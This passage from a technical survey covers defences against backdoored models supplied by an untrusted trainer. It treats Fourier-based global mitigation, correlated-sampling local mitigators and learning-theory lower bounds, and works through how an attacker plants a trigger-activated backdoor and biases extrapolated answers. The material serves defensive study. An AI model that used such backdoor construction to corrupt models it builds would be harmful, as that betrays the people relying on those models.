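| Labels and suspect model's outputs | Between −1 and 1 | −1 or 1 |
| Measure of loss | Average squared error | Probability of a mistake |
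| Assumption about the population | Some τ-heavy function has a loss of at most ε₀ | Some τ-heavy function with outputs ±1 has a loss of at most ε₀ |
| Suspect model's loss | At most ε₀, where ε₀ ≤ (τ/6)² | At most ε₀, where ε₀ ≤ (τ/12)² |
| Clean model's loss | At most ε₁, for any chosen ε₁ > ε₀ | At most ε₁, for any chosen ε₁ > 4ε₀ |
| Clean samples | O((s + log(1/τ)) / (τ²(ε₁ − ε₀))) | O((s + log(1/τ)) / (τ²(ε₁ − 4ε₀))) |
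| Queries to the suspect model | Polynomial in n, 1/τ and s | Polynomial in n, 1/τ and s |

Under these conditions the mitigator is secure in total variation distance. The binary version has a factor of 4 because a wrong output, +1 instead of −1, has a squared error of 4.

For a fixed τ, the number of clean samples doesn't depend on n, so a form with a thousand boxes needs no more than a form with twenty. The number of queries grows polynomially with n, but the theorem doesn't specify the polynomial.

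### Why every accurate model gives the same list

The proof compares the suspect model f with h, the τ-heavy function closest to the labels. The function h depends only on the population, and the proof requires only that it exist, so nobody has to find it.

Measure the distance between two functions by the square root of their average squared difference. Both f and h lie within √ε₀ of the labels, so by the triangle inequality they lie within 2√ε₀ of each other. By Parseval's identity,

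Σ_S (f̂(S) − ĥ(S))² ≤ 4ε₀.

No single term can exceed the sum, so for every set S

|f̂(S) − ĥ(S)| ≤ 2√ε₀ ≤ τ/3,

where the last step uses the condition ε₀ ≤ (τ/6)².

Since h is τ-heavy, each of its coefficients is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. If ĥ(S) is zero, then |f̂(S)| is at most τ/3. If |ĥ(S)| is at least τ, then |f̂(S)| is at least 2τ/3. The suspect model f therefore has no coefficients with absolute value strictly between τ/3 and 2τ/3, whatever Eve did to it. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm returns every set S with |f̂(S)| at least 2τ/3 and none with |f̂(S)| below τ/2, so it returns exactly the sets on which h has non-zero coefficients.

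Everything after this step depends only on the list and the clean samples. Eve can influence the output only if the Goldreich–Levin algorithm fails, and the defender can make the probability of failure negligible by increasing s. As the canonical distribution, Goldwasser and colleagues use the distribution of the same algorithm's output when it queries h instead of f.

The proof relies on the gap in the coefficients of h. If h had a coefficient of size 0.55τ, Eve could supply one accurate model in which that coefficient was slightly above the cut-off and another in which it was slightly below. The two lists would then differ, and so would the two clean models. Real labels may have a tail of small coefficients, but its total squared weight can be at most ε₀. This is at most τ²/36, a thirty-sixth of the squared weight of a single coefficient of size τ.

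### A backdoor in the majority of three

Suppose a form has at least thirteen boxes and the true verdict is the majority of the first three. Eve supplies a model that computes this majority but reverses its answer whenever boxes 4 to 13 all hold +1. Her clients put +1 in those ten boxes to trigger the reversal. The same pattern occurs by chance in 1/1,024 of filings. The majority is ½-heavy, so the binary version permits a loss of up to (1/24)² = 1/576, and Eve's model is within that limit.

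The function that is 1 when ten boxes all hold +1, and 0 otherwise, is the average of all 1,024 parities on those boxes. Eve's model is therefore

f(x) = Maj(x)·(1 − (2/1024)·Σ_T χ_T(x)),

where T runs over all sets of boxes from 4 to 13. Multiplying this out gives every coefficient of the backdoored model. The four original coefficients shrink from 1/2 to 1/2 − 1/1,024, or about 0.499. Another 4,092 coefficients, which were zero, now have size 1/1,024. A simpler bound would have been enough to show that the changes are small. Each reversed answer changes the product f(x)·χ_S(x) by 2, so a trigger that affects 1/1,024 of inputs can move a coefficient by at most 2/1,024.

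The Goldreich–Levin algorithm accepts coefficients of at least 1/3 and rejects those below 1/4, so its list contains only the four sets of the majority. The new coefficients couldn't cause an error even if they all fell into one group during the search. Their squares add up to about 0.004, while in any group containing a coefficient that the list could accept, the squares add up to at least 1/16. Almost all of the backdoor is in these 4,092 small coefficients, which the defender never copies.

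The office then estimates the four listed coefficients from clean filings. If each estimate is within 1/4 of the true value, the four errors add up to less than 1, so the sum has the correct sign on every input. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 730 clean filings are enough to achieve this with a failure probability of one in a billion. The office now has the exact majority function, and Eve's clients get the same verdicts as anyone else who fills in the first three boxes the same way.

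The simpler bound also shows that the binary version requires more accuracy than necessary. Suppose f and h both output ±1 and each have a loss of at most ε₀. They disagree on a fraction of at most 2ε₀ of inputs, so their coefficients differ by at most 4ε₀. This is no more than τ/3 whenever ε₀ ≤ τ/12, and the rest of the proof still works. Under this condition, a model of the majority of three could be wrong on one input in 24 instead of one in 576, although the bound on the clean model's loss, 4ε₀ plus a sampling error, would also be looser. The squared condition comes from deriving the corollary from the theorem for numerical labels, where Goldwasser and colleagues show by example that their technique needs a loss below τ².

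### Labels that no function fits

The theorem also covers non-realizable labels, which the proof handles by splitting the loss into two parts. Let ȳ(x) be the average label among filings with form x. For any function r,

L(r) = average of (r(x) − ȳ(x))² + V,

where V is the variance of the label given the form, averaged over all forms. No model can reduce V, since it measures how much people with identical forms differ.

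The clean model's loss then has three parts. The first comes from sampling error in the new coefficients. There are at most 4/τ² coefficients, and the sample size m is large enough to keep their errors' combined contribution to the loss below ε₁ − ε₀. The second is the part of ȳ that the listed parities can't express, and the third is V. Because h uses the same parities as the clean model, the second and third parts together are no larger than the loss of h. The clean model is therefore almost as accurate as the best τ-heavy function, and the bound doesn't depend on the suspect model's errors. If Eve's model was less accurate than h, the clean model can be more accurate than the one the office bought.

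Noise does count against the limit on ε₀, however. If a share η of all binary labels is flipped at random, then V = 4η(1 − η), which is about 0.04 when η is 1%. For the majority of three, Theorem 6.3 permits a loss of at most (1/12)², or about 0.007, so no model could qualify at that noise level. The binary version is no less strict. Its limit is 1/576, and Eve's backdoor takes up 1/1,024, which leaves room for about one flipped label in 1,300. Under the weaker condition ε₀ ≤ τ/12, the noise and the backdoor together could account for about 4% of labels.

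The re-estimation step tolerates far more noise than this. Random flips multiply each of the four true averages by 1 − 2η. With 10% of labels flipped, the office would measure coefficients near 0.4 instead of 0.5. The sign of the sum would still give the correct majority, though the office would need more filings to be sure. The tight limit comes from the listing step, where the proof must cover the case in which Eve chose every error the loss permits.

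### Logarithmic degree: faster than learning from samples

The majority of three is a poor example of why mitigation is useful, because an office with clean data could learn the rule without Eve's help. Each of the three relevant boxes agrees with the verdict 75% of the time, so simple correlations would reveal them. Mitigation is more useful for rules that depend on more boxes.

The degree of a function is the size of the largest set with a non-zero coefficient. A function that depends on at most d of the n boxes, called a d-junta, has degree at most d. So does a decision tree with at most d questions on any path. If a function has degree d and outputs ±1, every coefficient is a whole multiple of 2^(1−d). For a d-junta, this is because each coefficient is an average of ±1 over 2^d cases. The sum of 2^d such terms is even, so the average is a multiple of 2/2^d = 2^(1−d).

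If d = log₂ n, every non-zero coefficient is at least 2/n, so Goldwasser and colleagues' binary version works with τ = 2/n. The mitigator then runs in time polynomial in n and s, but it requires the suspect model's loss to be of order 1/n².

When there is no model to query, the standard approach is the low-degree algorithm, which Linial, Mansour and Nisan published in 1993. It uses random samples to estimate the coefficient of every set of up to log n boxes. There are roughly n^(log n) such sets, which grows faster than any polynomial. Also in 1993, Avrim Blum and three co-authors conjectured that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn juntas on log n bits from random samples. Golowich and Moitra assumed a version of this conjecture in their 2024 work on watermarks for language models.

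For a form with 128 boxes and a rule of degree 7, the low-degree algorithm has to estimate about 100 billion coefficients. The mitigator re-estimates at most 4,096, because a rule of that degree has no more than 4,096 non-zero coefficients. However, the binary version requires Eve's model to be wrong on no more than one filing in 590,000, or one in 768 under the weaker condition.

The mitigator saves computing time but doesn't reduce the amount of clean data needed. For a fixed accuracy target, its sample count grows roughly as n². There are only about 2^(n + log² n) juntas on log n bits, so a learner with unlimited computing time could find a good one using a number of samples roughly proportional to n.

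If the conjecture is true, Eve can't have trained the accurate model in polynomial time from random samples alone. Eve must have used more than polynomial time, had answers to chosen queries, or known the rule already. The first possibility fits the outsourcing story quite well, because a company with a large data centre can examine 100 billion sets once, and the tax office can then use the result without trusting the company. The advantage disappears if the supplier and client have the same data and computers.

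### Other classes and other input distributions

No published work up to October 2026 seems to extend this kind of whole-model mitigation to another class of functions or to non-uniform inputs. The uniformity assumption is hard to drop because the form of Parseval's identity used here depends on it. On real tax forms, where some boxes almost always go together, different parities would be correlated, and a large coefficient would no longer identify one particular set.

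Halfspaces would be a natural next class. A halfspace gives each input a weighted score and compares it with a threshold, so it can combine weak evidence from many boxes. Two papers from 2025 deal with halfspaces and untrustworthy sources, but neither repairs a finished model. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) learns a halfspace from scratch, using data that an adversary has partly contaminated. Before the contamination, the inputs are uniform bit strings, as in Theorem 6.3. If the adversary controls a share η of the sample, the learner aims for an error of at most a polynomial in η, plus ε, with 95% probability. An office that can quickly learn a good halfspace from slightly contaminated data has less reason to start from Eve's model, and so less need for a mitigator.

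*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) is closer to the outsourcing problem. It covers a family of bell-shaped input distributions. The trainer delivers a classifier with a prescribed structure, which lets the client check whether any edit of length at most r would change the answer on a given input. If the trainer followed the algorithm, the check succeeds on all but an O(r + ε) fraction of inputs. An untrusted company can therefore do all the training. However, the running time, d^Õ(1/ε²) for inputs with d coordinates, grows very quickly as ε shrinks, and the deterministic version relies on an unproved assumption about randomised computation.

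The two guarantees protect against different attacks. The structural check would expose the address trick, but a stable answer can still be one that Eve chose. The Fourier method removes Eve's influence on the answer but does not guarantee that small edits leave it unchanged. For example, changing one box can reverse the answer even for the majority of three.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest two ways forward: finding broader families of populations with suitable structure, and using the model's code and weights instead of only its answers. In April 2026, Alam and Saalmann still listed it as an open question what mathematical structure mitigation requires.

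## Local mitigation: correcting one prediction at a time for linear and polynomial targets

An office with a single filing to judge doesn't need a whole clean model. Goldwasser and colleagues give three local mitigators, which query the suspect model at random points and combine the answers into a prediction for one input, x*. All three predict real numbers, so an office could use them to estimate how much tax a person owes, provided the amount is close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial of the entries on the form.

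The theorems don't cover a classifier that returns only "fraud" or "honest". If those labels are −1 and +1, a linear function can't fit them. It changes steadily across the domain, so it can't be close to −1 on many filings and close to +1 on many others without taking intermediate values on many more.

Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold T. The office can use a local mitigator on such a classifier if it can see the scores and if the true scores are also numbers close to a linear function. The verdict can then differ from the canonical one only when the canonical score is within δ of T. To handle these cases, the office can flag every filing whose mitigated score exceeds T − δ. Except with negligible probability, this catches every filing with a canonical score of T or more, but auditors also have to read some filings with canonical scores between T − 2δ and T.

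### Why the old trick fails on a convex domain

The earlier defence for linear functions modulo a number queried the model at a uniformly random u and at x* − u, then added the answers. It worked because modular arithmetic, unlike arithmetic on real numbers, wraps around, so x* − u was uniformly random whatever x* was.

Suppose the valid inputs fill a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. If u is uniform on this ball, then x* − u is uniform on a ball of the same size centred on x*. If n = 100 and x* is on the edge of the domain, the two balls overlap in a region that fits inside a ball of radius 0.866, which has 0.866¹⁰⁰ of the domain's volume, or less than a millionth. Almost every query at x* − u therefore falls outside the domain, where the model's accuracy on real filings is no evidence of how it will answer. The few queries inside the domain land in a region so small that Eve can corrupt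 all of it without visibly lowering the model's accuracy. Even when x* is halfway between the centre and the edge, fewer than 4% of these queries land in the domain.

### Two uniform points on one line

The defender needs two query points that together determine the answer at x*. Each point must be uniformly distributed over the domain, so that Eve's errors are unlikely to affect it. Goldwasser and colleagues' correlated sampling lemma provides two such points on a line through x*.

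The first point, x, is drawn uniformly from the domain. Let t be the length of the segment that starts at x*, passes through x and ends at the boundary. The second point, x′, also has to lie on this segment, but drawing it uniformly from the segment is unsafe. If x* is the centre of the ball, half of the points drawn this way lie within 0.5 of the centre. As in the attack on smoothing, Eve could corrupt that whole inner ball without any visible loss of accuracy, and so spoil half of the second readings.

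The correct rule comes from volumes. A share rⁿ of the unit ball lies within distance r of the centre, so the distance of a uniform point has density n·rⁿ⁻¹. The same reasoning works for any convex domain and any x* in it. Picture a thin cone with its tip at x*, running along the segment to the boundary. Its cross-section grows in proportion to rⁿ⁻¹, so a uniform point that falls in the cone has a distance r from x* with density

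q(r) = n·rⁿ⁻¹ / tⁿ, for r between 0 and t.

To draw from this density, the defender picks a uniform number p between 0 and 1 and places x′ at distance t·p^(1/n) from x*.

The point x′ is then uniform on the whole domain, because it has the same direction from x* as the uniform point x and, given that direction, its distance from x* has the same distribution as x's. The argument uses convexity to guarantee that a line from x* leaves the domain only once. The defender must also be able to sample uniformly from the domain and find where a line meets its boundary.

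Goldwasser and colleagues connect the tempting mistake with the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. A random point has zero probability of lying on any particular line, and conditioning on an event of zero probability has no unique meaning. If we approximate the line by a thin tube of constant width, the point is uniform along it, but if we approximate it by a thin cone, the density is proportional to rⁿ⁻¹. The cone is the right approximation here because the line is drawn from x* in a random direction.

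### Extrapolating back to x*

Let h be an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Along any line from x*, it depends only on the distance r:

h(r) = β + α·r, where β = h(x*).

Two readings on the line determine β. If the points are at distances r and r′, then

h(x*) = (1 − λ)·h(x) + λ·h(x′), where λ = r/(r − r′).

Suppose h(r) = 2 + 0.3r and the defender reads the values at r = 0.9 and r′ = 0.6, which are 2.27 and 2.18. Then λ = 3, so the weights are −2 and 3, and the result is −4.54 + 6.54 = 2. If each reading could be off by up to 0.01, the result could be off by up to 0.05, because the absolute values of the weights sum to 5.

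High dimensions make this much worse. In 100 dimensions, a quarter of uniform points lie less than 0.986 of the way from x* to the boundary, and a quarter lie more than 0.997 of the way. Two readings at those distances are only 0.011 apart, and the defender has to extrapolate from them across nearly the whole line. The weights are about 91.5 and −90.5. They add up to 1, so an identical error in both readings doesn't grow. But if one reading is 0.01 too high and the other 0.01 too low, the result is off by about 1.8.

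Eve can exploit this growth. Suppose she knows her client's filing x* in advance and adds K·(1 − r/t) to the correct answer at every point except x*. In 100 dimensions, most points are very close to the boundary, so she typically changes an answer by about K/100. But the added error is linear in r and equals K at r = 0. Every pair of readings therefore gives the same wrong answer, h(x*) + K, so repeating the procedure doesn't help.

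### The basic algorithm and its guarantee

Goldwasser and colleagues' basic linear mitigator works as follows.

1. Draw x uniformly from the domain, and draw x′ on the same line by the rule above.
2. Compute λ, and discard the pair if |λ| is more than 4n, which happens when the two points are too close together.
3. Query the suspect model f at both points and compute g = (1 − λ)·f(x) + λ·f(x′).
4. Do this for 320s pairs and output the median of the values of g.

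The limit on λ controls how far small errors can grow. Taking the median limits the effect of large errors, because a wildly wrong reading affects the median no more than any other value on the same side of it.

Theorem 7.1 applies when the inputs are uniform on a known convex set inside the unit ball and some affine function h, which serves as the canonical model, is within δ/(20n) of the true label on all but a share ε ≤ 1/100 of the population. The suspect model must meet the same error bound. Then, for every x*, the mitigator's answer is within δ of h(x*) except with negligible probability. The mitigator makes O(s) queries, uses no clean samples and runs in time O(sn).

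The proof mostly adds up errors. Apart from the exceptional inputs, f and h are both within δ/(20n) of the label, so they are within δ/(10n) of each other. When |λ| is at most 4n, the sizes of the two weights sum to at most 9n, so the result is off by at most 0.9δ. The chance that an exceptional input spoils a pair that survived step 2 is at most 32ε, or 32%, so each surviving estimate is good with probability at least 68%. The median can be bad only if at least half of these estimates are bad, and the probability of that falls exponentially with s.

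With s = 20, the mitigator makes at most 12,800 queries and fails with probability below one in 100 million. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, but screening 100 million filings would take more than a trillion queries. The proof's constants are conservative, since it guarantees only that 12.5% of pairs survive step 2, while about 78% do in 100 dimensions.

The accuracy requirement is a bigger obstacle. If the office wants answers within $100 and the form has 100 entries, Eve's model must be within five cents of the true figure on 99% of filings. The true figures must also be within five cents of a single affine function on 99% of filings. An income tax with brackets would fail this test, because each bracket has its own slope. The theorem allows non-realizable labels, since 1% of them can be arbitrary, but it doesn't allow noise of a few dollars on most filings.

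The saving in clean data also depends on n. Confirming that Eve's error rate is about 1% takes hundreds or thousands of clean filings, which would be enough to fit the linear function without Eve when n is 100. The saving is clearer when n is many thousands, since only the number of filings needed to learn from scratch grows with n.

Eve can still shift the answer within the window of δ, though under the theorem's conditions the tilt K·(1 − r/t) doesn't move it as far as the window's edge. In 100 dimensions, a tilt small enough to meet the accuracy requirement moves the answer by only a few per cent of δ. But Eve chooses the direction of the error, and she can make it the same every time.

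### Estimating and subtracting the attacker's bias

The second linear mitigator stops Eve from pushing the answer consistently in one direction and slows the growth of errors, but it needs clean samples and a stronger assumption about the population, which Goldwasser and colleagues call benign noise. Each label must equal h(x) + η, where the noise η is independent of x and symmetric about zero. The noise must also be subgaussian, which means that large values are about as rare as under a normal distribution. Its scale can be at most about 0.4·δ/n when ε = 0.1. The suspect model must be within δ/n of the label on at least 90% of the population, but Eve can otherwise choose it freely.

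This time the first point, x, comes from a clean sample, so the office knows its true label y. It draws x′ on the same line as before, queries the model there and computes

g = (1 − λ)·y + λ·f(x′).

Eve can affect only the second reading. If y′ is the label that x′ would have had, then

g = h(x*) + λ·(f(x′) − y′) + noise,

where the noise is symmetric about zero. The middle term is the bias that Eve controls. The office can't calculate it, because nobody has labelled x′.

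The office can, however, calculate the same quantity with the two points swapped. At the clean point x it knows both the model's answer and the true label, so it computes

b = λ′·(f(x) − y), where λ′ = r′/(r′ − r).

Swapping x and x′ doesn't change their joint distribution, so b has the same distribution as the bias. The office computes g from one pair and b from a different pair, then subtracts b from g to get an estimate whose distribution is symmetric about h(x*).

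It must use two different pairs because the difference between two quantities with the same distribution need not be symmetric. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example in which (X, Y) is equally likely to be (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, −1). X and Y have the same distribution, but X − Y is −1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, so its mean is zero but its median is −1. If X and Y come from separate pairs, they are independent and X − Y is symmetric about zero.

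### Why a mean of medians

The corrected estimates are centred on h(x*), but the proof shows only that at least two-thirds of them lie within 24δ of it. The rest can be anywhere, because Eve's model can return arbitrarily large numbers on its exceptional inputs. The office therefore has to combine the estimates in a way that averages out the ordinary spread without letting the outliers distort the result.

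The standard tool for this, the median of means, can fail here. It splits the estimates into batches, averages each batch and takes the median of the averages, which works when most batches contain no outliers. But up to a third of the estimates here can be outliers, so the probability that a batch contains at least one is up to 5/9 for a batch of two and up to 98% for a batch of ten. A single huge value can ruin its batch's average, and if this happens in most batches, the median is wrong too.

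Goldwasser and colleagues reverse the order by splitting m estimates into about √m batches of about √m each, taking the median of each batch and then averaging the medians. A batch of 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1,000 has a mean of 200 but a median of 1. The median stays reasonable as long as outliers make up less than half of the batch, which is very likely in a large batch when at most a third of all estimates are outliers. Averaging the medians reduces the remaining spread.

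This estimator needs a symmetric distribution because the median of an asymmetric one differs from its mean, and averaging many such medians would not remove that bias. Subtracting b makes the distribution symmetric, so the average of the medians is an unbiased estimate of h(x*). Goldwasser and colleagues note that a 2023 algorithm by Novikov, Steurer and Tiegel converges faster, but they see simplicity as an advantage in a security mechanism.

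Theorem 7.7 states the result. With s clean samples and 2s queries, the mitigator turns a model with an accuracy of δ/n into predictions with an error of at most

(1/n + ln(s)/s^(1/4))·δ,

except on a share ε of the population and with negligible probability. If s is √n·ln(n) and n is large enough, the error is at most δ/n^(1/10). Errors then grow by a factor of n^0.9 instead of a multiple of n, and the sample count is far below the n or so that learning from scratch would need.

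These are statements about very large n and s. The proof bounds the probability of failure by 4·exp(−ln(s)²/1152), which is below 1 only when s exceeds about 2 × 10¹⁷. An office with 100 entries and a few thousand clean filings would do better to fit its own linear function by least squares. The more useful part of the theorem is that the mitigator is unbiased, and the proof of this doesn't rely on these constants. If the office ran the mitigator on the same filing many times with fresh samples, the average would approach h(x*) whatever Eve had done, although she can still influence how widely the individual answers vary.

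### Polynomials

A polynomial of degree d in n variables becomes a one-variable polynomial of degree at most d when restricted to a line. Its values at d + 1 other points on a line through x* therefore determine its value at x*.

This idea is decades old for finite fields, where arithmetic wraps around. Alam and Saalmann describe a version in which the defender picks a random direction b and queries the model at x* + b, x* + 2b, and so on, up to x* + (d + 1)b. Each query on its own is uniformly distributed, so if the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs, all the answers are correct with probability at least 2/3. Other versions tolerate an error rate that doesn't shrink as the degree grows. *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries* (2026) relies on a classical one that works for any function that disagrees with the polynomial on at most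 a quarter of inputs. That version recovers the polynomial's exact value at any point with probability at least 2/3, as long as the field is large compared with the square of the degree.

Over the real numbers, evenly spaced points on a line have the wrong distribution, and interpolation can greatly magnify small errors. Small errors don't arise in a finite field, where a value is either right or wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues solve the distribution problem with correlated sampling. They draw one uniform point x and then resample d more distances on the same line with density proportional to rⁿ⁻¹, so that each of the d + 1 points is uniform on the domain. The mitigator queries the model at these points, fits the one-variable polynomial and records its value at x*. It repeats this on s random lines and outputs the median.

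The second problem remains, because the weights can greatly magnify small errors in the readings. For a quadratic with readings at distances 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the weights that recover the value at zero are 6, −8 and 3. In 100 dimensions, three typical points lie at about 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998 of the length of the line, and the weights are roughly 5,700, −17,800 and 12,000. An error of one cent in each reading could then change the result by about $355.

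Theorem 7.12 makes this precise. The inputs must again be uniform on a known convex set inside the unit ball. To guarantee an answer within δ₁ of the canonical polynomial at every x*, Goldwasser and colleagues require both the polynomial and the suspect model to be within

δ₀ = δ₁ / (4·(80nd²)^d)

of the label, on all but a share ε ≤ 1/(20d) of the population. The mitigator makes s(d + 1) queries and uses no clean samples.

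The large factor comes from points that happen to fall close together. The proof divides each line into 20d² intervals of equal probability. By a birthday-problem argument, the chance that no two points fall in the same or neighbouring intervals is at least 5/6. The points are then at least 1/(40nd²) apart, and a 1962 bound by Gautschi on the equations for fitting a polynomial limits error growth to (80nd²)^d. The chance that an exceptional input spoils any of the d + 1 readings is at most 1/5. On average, therefore, at least 19 lines in 30 give a good estimate, which is enough for the median.

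Learning a degree-d polynomial in n variables from scratch takes a number of samples that grows at least as fast as n raised to a constant multiple of d. A quadratic in 100 variables has 5,151 coefficients, and a cubic has 176,851. A method that needs no samples and only a few queries per line therefore saves more samples as the degree rises.

But the accuracy requirement rises even faster. For a quadratic with n = 100, the model's tolerance must be about four billion times finer than the one the office wants for its answers. For a cubic and a target of $100, the theorem requires finer accuracy than double-precision arithmetic can represent for amounts of $10,000 or more. The true growth is milder than the proof's bound, since the typical quadratic weights above have a combined size of about 36,000. Some growth of order n to a multiple of d is still unavoidable if the defender must recover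 the true polynomial's value, as the next section explains.

### A self-corrector built for testing

Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2022), in *Low Degree Testing over the Reals*, had already built a procedure that corrects polynomials over the real numbers, but they used it to test whether an unknown function f is a polynomial of degree d or disagrees with every such polynomial on more than a share ε of inputs. Their tester constructs a corrected function g from f and then checks whether f and g agree on random inputs.

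To find g at a point p very close to the origin, they draw a point q from a standard normal distribution and query f at p + q, p + 2q and so on up to p + (d + 1)q. For an affine function the formula is

2·f(p + q) − f(p + 2q) = f(p).

Because p is tiny compared with q, the distribution of the query points barely depends on p, so the majority answer over many draws of q is reliable. For a point outside a small ball around the origin, the method computes g at d + 1 points inside the ball and extrapolates. The ball has radius (3d)⁻⁶, which is 1/729 for an affine function (d = 1).

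The test makes O(d⁵ + (d²/ε)·log(1/ε)) queries, regardless of n, and *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024) removes the logarithm. The test also works for an unknown input distribution, as long as the tester can sample from it. This is an advantage over Goldwasser and colleagues' mitigators, which need uniform inputs on a known domain.

Models that are never exactly right need the approximate version of the test, which has two weaknesses as a defence against backdoors. First, to guarantee that the test accepts f, Arora and colleagues assume that f is close to a polynomial at every point, which a backdoored model violates by design. They suggest that the test should also tolerate a function that is wrong on some inputs, provided the chance of querying one is small, but they don't work this out. Second, the corrector queries normally distributed points, so accuracy on real filings wouldn't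 show that the model is right at those points.

The other weakness is how fast errors grow. In the general approximate test, the error grows by a factor of 2^((2n)^O(d)). Goldwasser and colleagues' factor is exponentially smaller, at O(nd²)^d. For additive functions, where f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), Arora and colleagues have a better analysis that needs only O(log n) bits of precision.

A tester can also reject f and stop if the readings contradict one another. A mitigator such as the tax office can't, because it has already accepted Eve's model and needs a figure for the current filing.

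### Other distributions and later defences

The sampling step doesn't seem to need uniform inputs, though Goldwasser and colleagues prove only the uniform case. If the inputs have a known density w, the cone argument gives a density along each line proportional to w·rⁿ⁻¹, and a point drawn from it has the same distribution as the population. The shape of w would affect how fast errors grow. With a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions and x* at the centre, typical distances are 9.5 and 10.45, so the extrapolation weights are about 11 and −10, instead of 91.5 and −90.5. The defender would still have to know w, which is hard to estimate for forms with a hundred related entries.

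More recent defences that act on one input at a time take a different approach. *BDFirewall* (2025) is designed for users who can only query the model, like the tax office using Eve's web service. It tries to locate the trigger in the input, remove it and reconstruct what was underneath, with a separate stage for each of three kinds of trigger. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) corrects the model while it runs, using directions in its latent space (the network's internal representation of an input), so it requires access to more than the model's answers.

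These methods are meant for deep networks on data such as images, where no linear function or low-degree polynomial fits the labels well. However, cleaning the input works only if it contains something to remove. It might undo a doctored address, but it doesn't help when a person on Eve's secret list sends in an ordinary filing with no trigger pattern. Correlated sampling handles both cases because the mitigator almost never queries the model at or near the filing in question.

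In their April 2026 notes, Alam and Saalmann list several open questions about extending this idea, including how well such methods would work in practice and whether a defender could combine them with randomized smoothing. They also ask whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way. For a language model, that would mean finding random prompts whose answers together determine the answer to a given prompt, just as a linear function's values at two points on a line determine its value at every other point on that line.

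## When removal is no cheaper than learning again: lower bounds and accuracy limits

A mitigator that worked for any distribution of inputs, not just uniform ones, would be far more useful than those of Goldwasser and colleagues, but it couldn't save the office much computing time. That limit follows from a theorem about learning in general, which Feldman (2009) proved in *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning*.

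In agnostic learning, the non-realizable version of PAC learning, the learner must output a hypothesis whose error is at most ε above that of the best function in the class. In 1994, Kearns, Schapire and Sellie asked whether chosen queries ever help with this task and conjectured that they don't. Feldman proved them right for learners that must cope with every input distribution. He converts any such learner that uses queries into one that uses only random samples. The new learner takes as long as the old one does with ε/2 and δ/2, plus a term of order

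(d·log(d/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε²,

which is also the number of samples it needs. Here d is the VC dimension of the class together with every hypothesis the learner might output.

### A lookup table in place of Eve's model

Applied to the tax office, Feldman's proof goes as follows.

1. Draw a large sample of audited filings.
2. Wherever two identical forms have opposite verdicts, delete the pair. Every classifier gets exactly one of the two wrong, so the deletion doesn't change which classifier fits best.
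3. Put the remaining filings in a table. Let f be the function that returns the recorded verdict for any form in the table and a fixed verdict, say "honest", for every other form.
4. Run the query-based learner on a made-up population, in which filings come only from the table and each row is equally likely. When the learner asks for a random sample, draw a row. When it queries a form, answer with f.

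The learner has to succeed on the made-up population because its guarantee covers every input distribution. Most of its queries may get a meaningless answer of "honest", but the forms in those queries never occur in the made-up population, so the answers can't affect its error there. Its output therefore fits the table almost as well as anything in the class. If the table is large enough, every hypothesis the learner could output has nearly the same error on the table as on real filings, so the output is also good for real filings. This last step is why d has to count those hypotheses, since a learner free to output the table itself would fit it perfectly without learning anything about other filings.

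With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 70,000 filings, ignoring constants.

The function f also qualifies as a suspect model, since it makes no mistakes on the made-up population. A mitigator that works for every input distribution would have to accept it and return an accurate clean model. The office could then leave Eve out and give its own table to the mitigator, so relearning would take about as long as mitigation. Goldwasser and colleagues reach the same conclusion by supposing that Eve is honest and her model is exactly the true labelling function. The problem remains with a looser accuracy target, since Feldman notes that his proof also covers learners that only promise a fixed multiple of the best possible error, plus a constant.

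The theorem limits running time only. It doesn't rule out a distribution-free mitigator that needs fewer audited filings than relearning does.

### Noisy parities: where queries do help

The lookup-table argument fails against a mitigator that assumes uniform inputs. A form with 100 boxes has about 10³⁰ possible versions and the table contains at most 70,000 of them, so the made-up population is far from uniform and the mitigator's guarantee doesn't apply to it. The global mitigator would make no progress, because its search for large Fourier coefficients queries random forms. Almost none of these are in the table, so the model would seem to output "honest" for every form.

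Queries can make an enormous difference when inputs are uniform. Suppose a filing is honest exactly when an even number of the boxes in some secret set S hold −1, and auditors get 0.5% of verdicts wrong at random. If the auditors made no mistakes, the office could find S from slightly more than n filings by solving linear equations. With mistakes, it could pick n filings and hope all their verdicts are right. The chance of that is about 61% for n = 100, but around 10⁻²² for n = 10,000. According to Feldman, the best known algorithm takes 2^O(n/log n) steps. Cryptographers rely on the assumption that no efficient algorithm exists, and they call this assumption learning parity with noise.

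The problem is easy when the model is accurate. A parity has a single non-zero Fourier coefficient, of size 1, so τ = 1 and the binary version of the global mitigator works on any model with a loss of up to 1/144, or about 0.7%. The auditors' mistakes account for 0.5 percentage points of this, so Eve can corrupt about one form in 500 and the Goldreich–Levin algorithm will still find S in polynomial time.

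Feldman proved a similar gap under the weaker assumption that one-way functions exist. In the simplest form of his construction, each input has two parts, z and x, and the label is π(z)·χ_S(x), where χ_S is a parity and π is a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. Random samples almost never repeat a value of z, so the labels look like independent coin flips. A learner with queries can fix z and vary x, which leaves the parity or its negative. The full construction has several layers so that the learner can also recover the key to π.

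Any claim that global mitigation saves more than a polynomial factor of computing time has to rest on an unproved assumption of this kind, because proving the gap without one would also prove that P ≠ NP. The local mitigators' savings in samples don't depend on such an assumption, since a learner needs on the order of n samples to fit a linear function, however fast it computes.

The choice of queries also matters. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) describes a result by Awasthi and colleagues about queries that differ from a random sample in at most a fixed number of bits. Even when inputs are uniform, any class that is agnostically learnable with such queries is also learnable without them. A defender who queries only forms that resemble real filings may therefore lose the advantage of making queries. The alternative is to query Eve's model on random combinations of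 entries that no taxpayer would submit, but its accuracy on real filings does not show whether its answers there are correct.

### The price of checking the assumption

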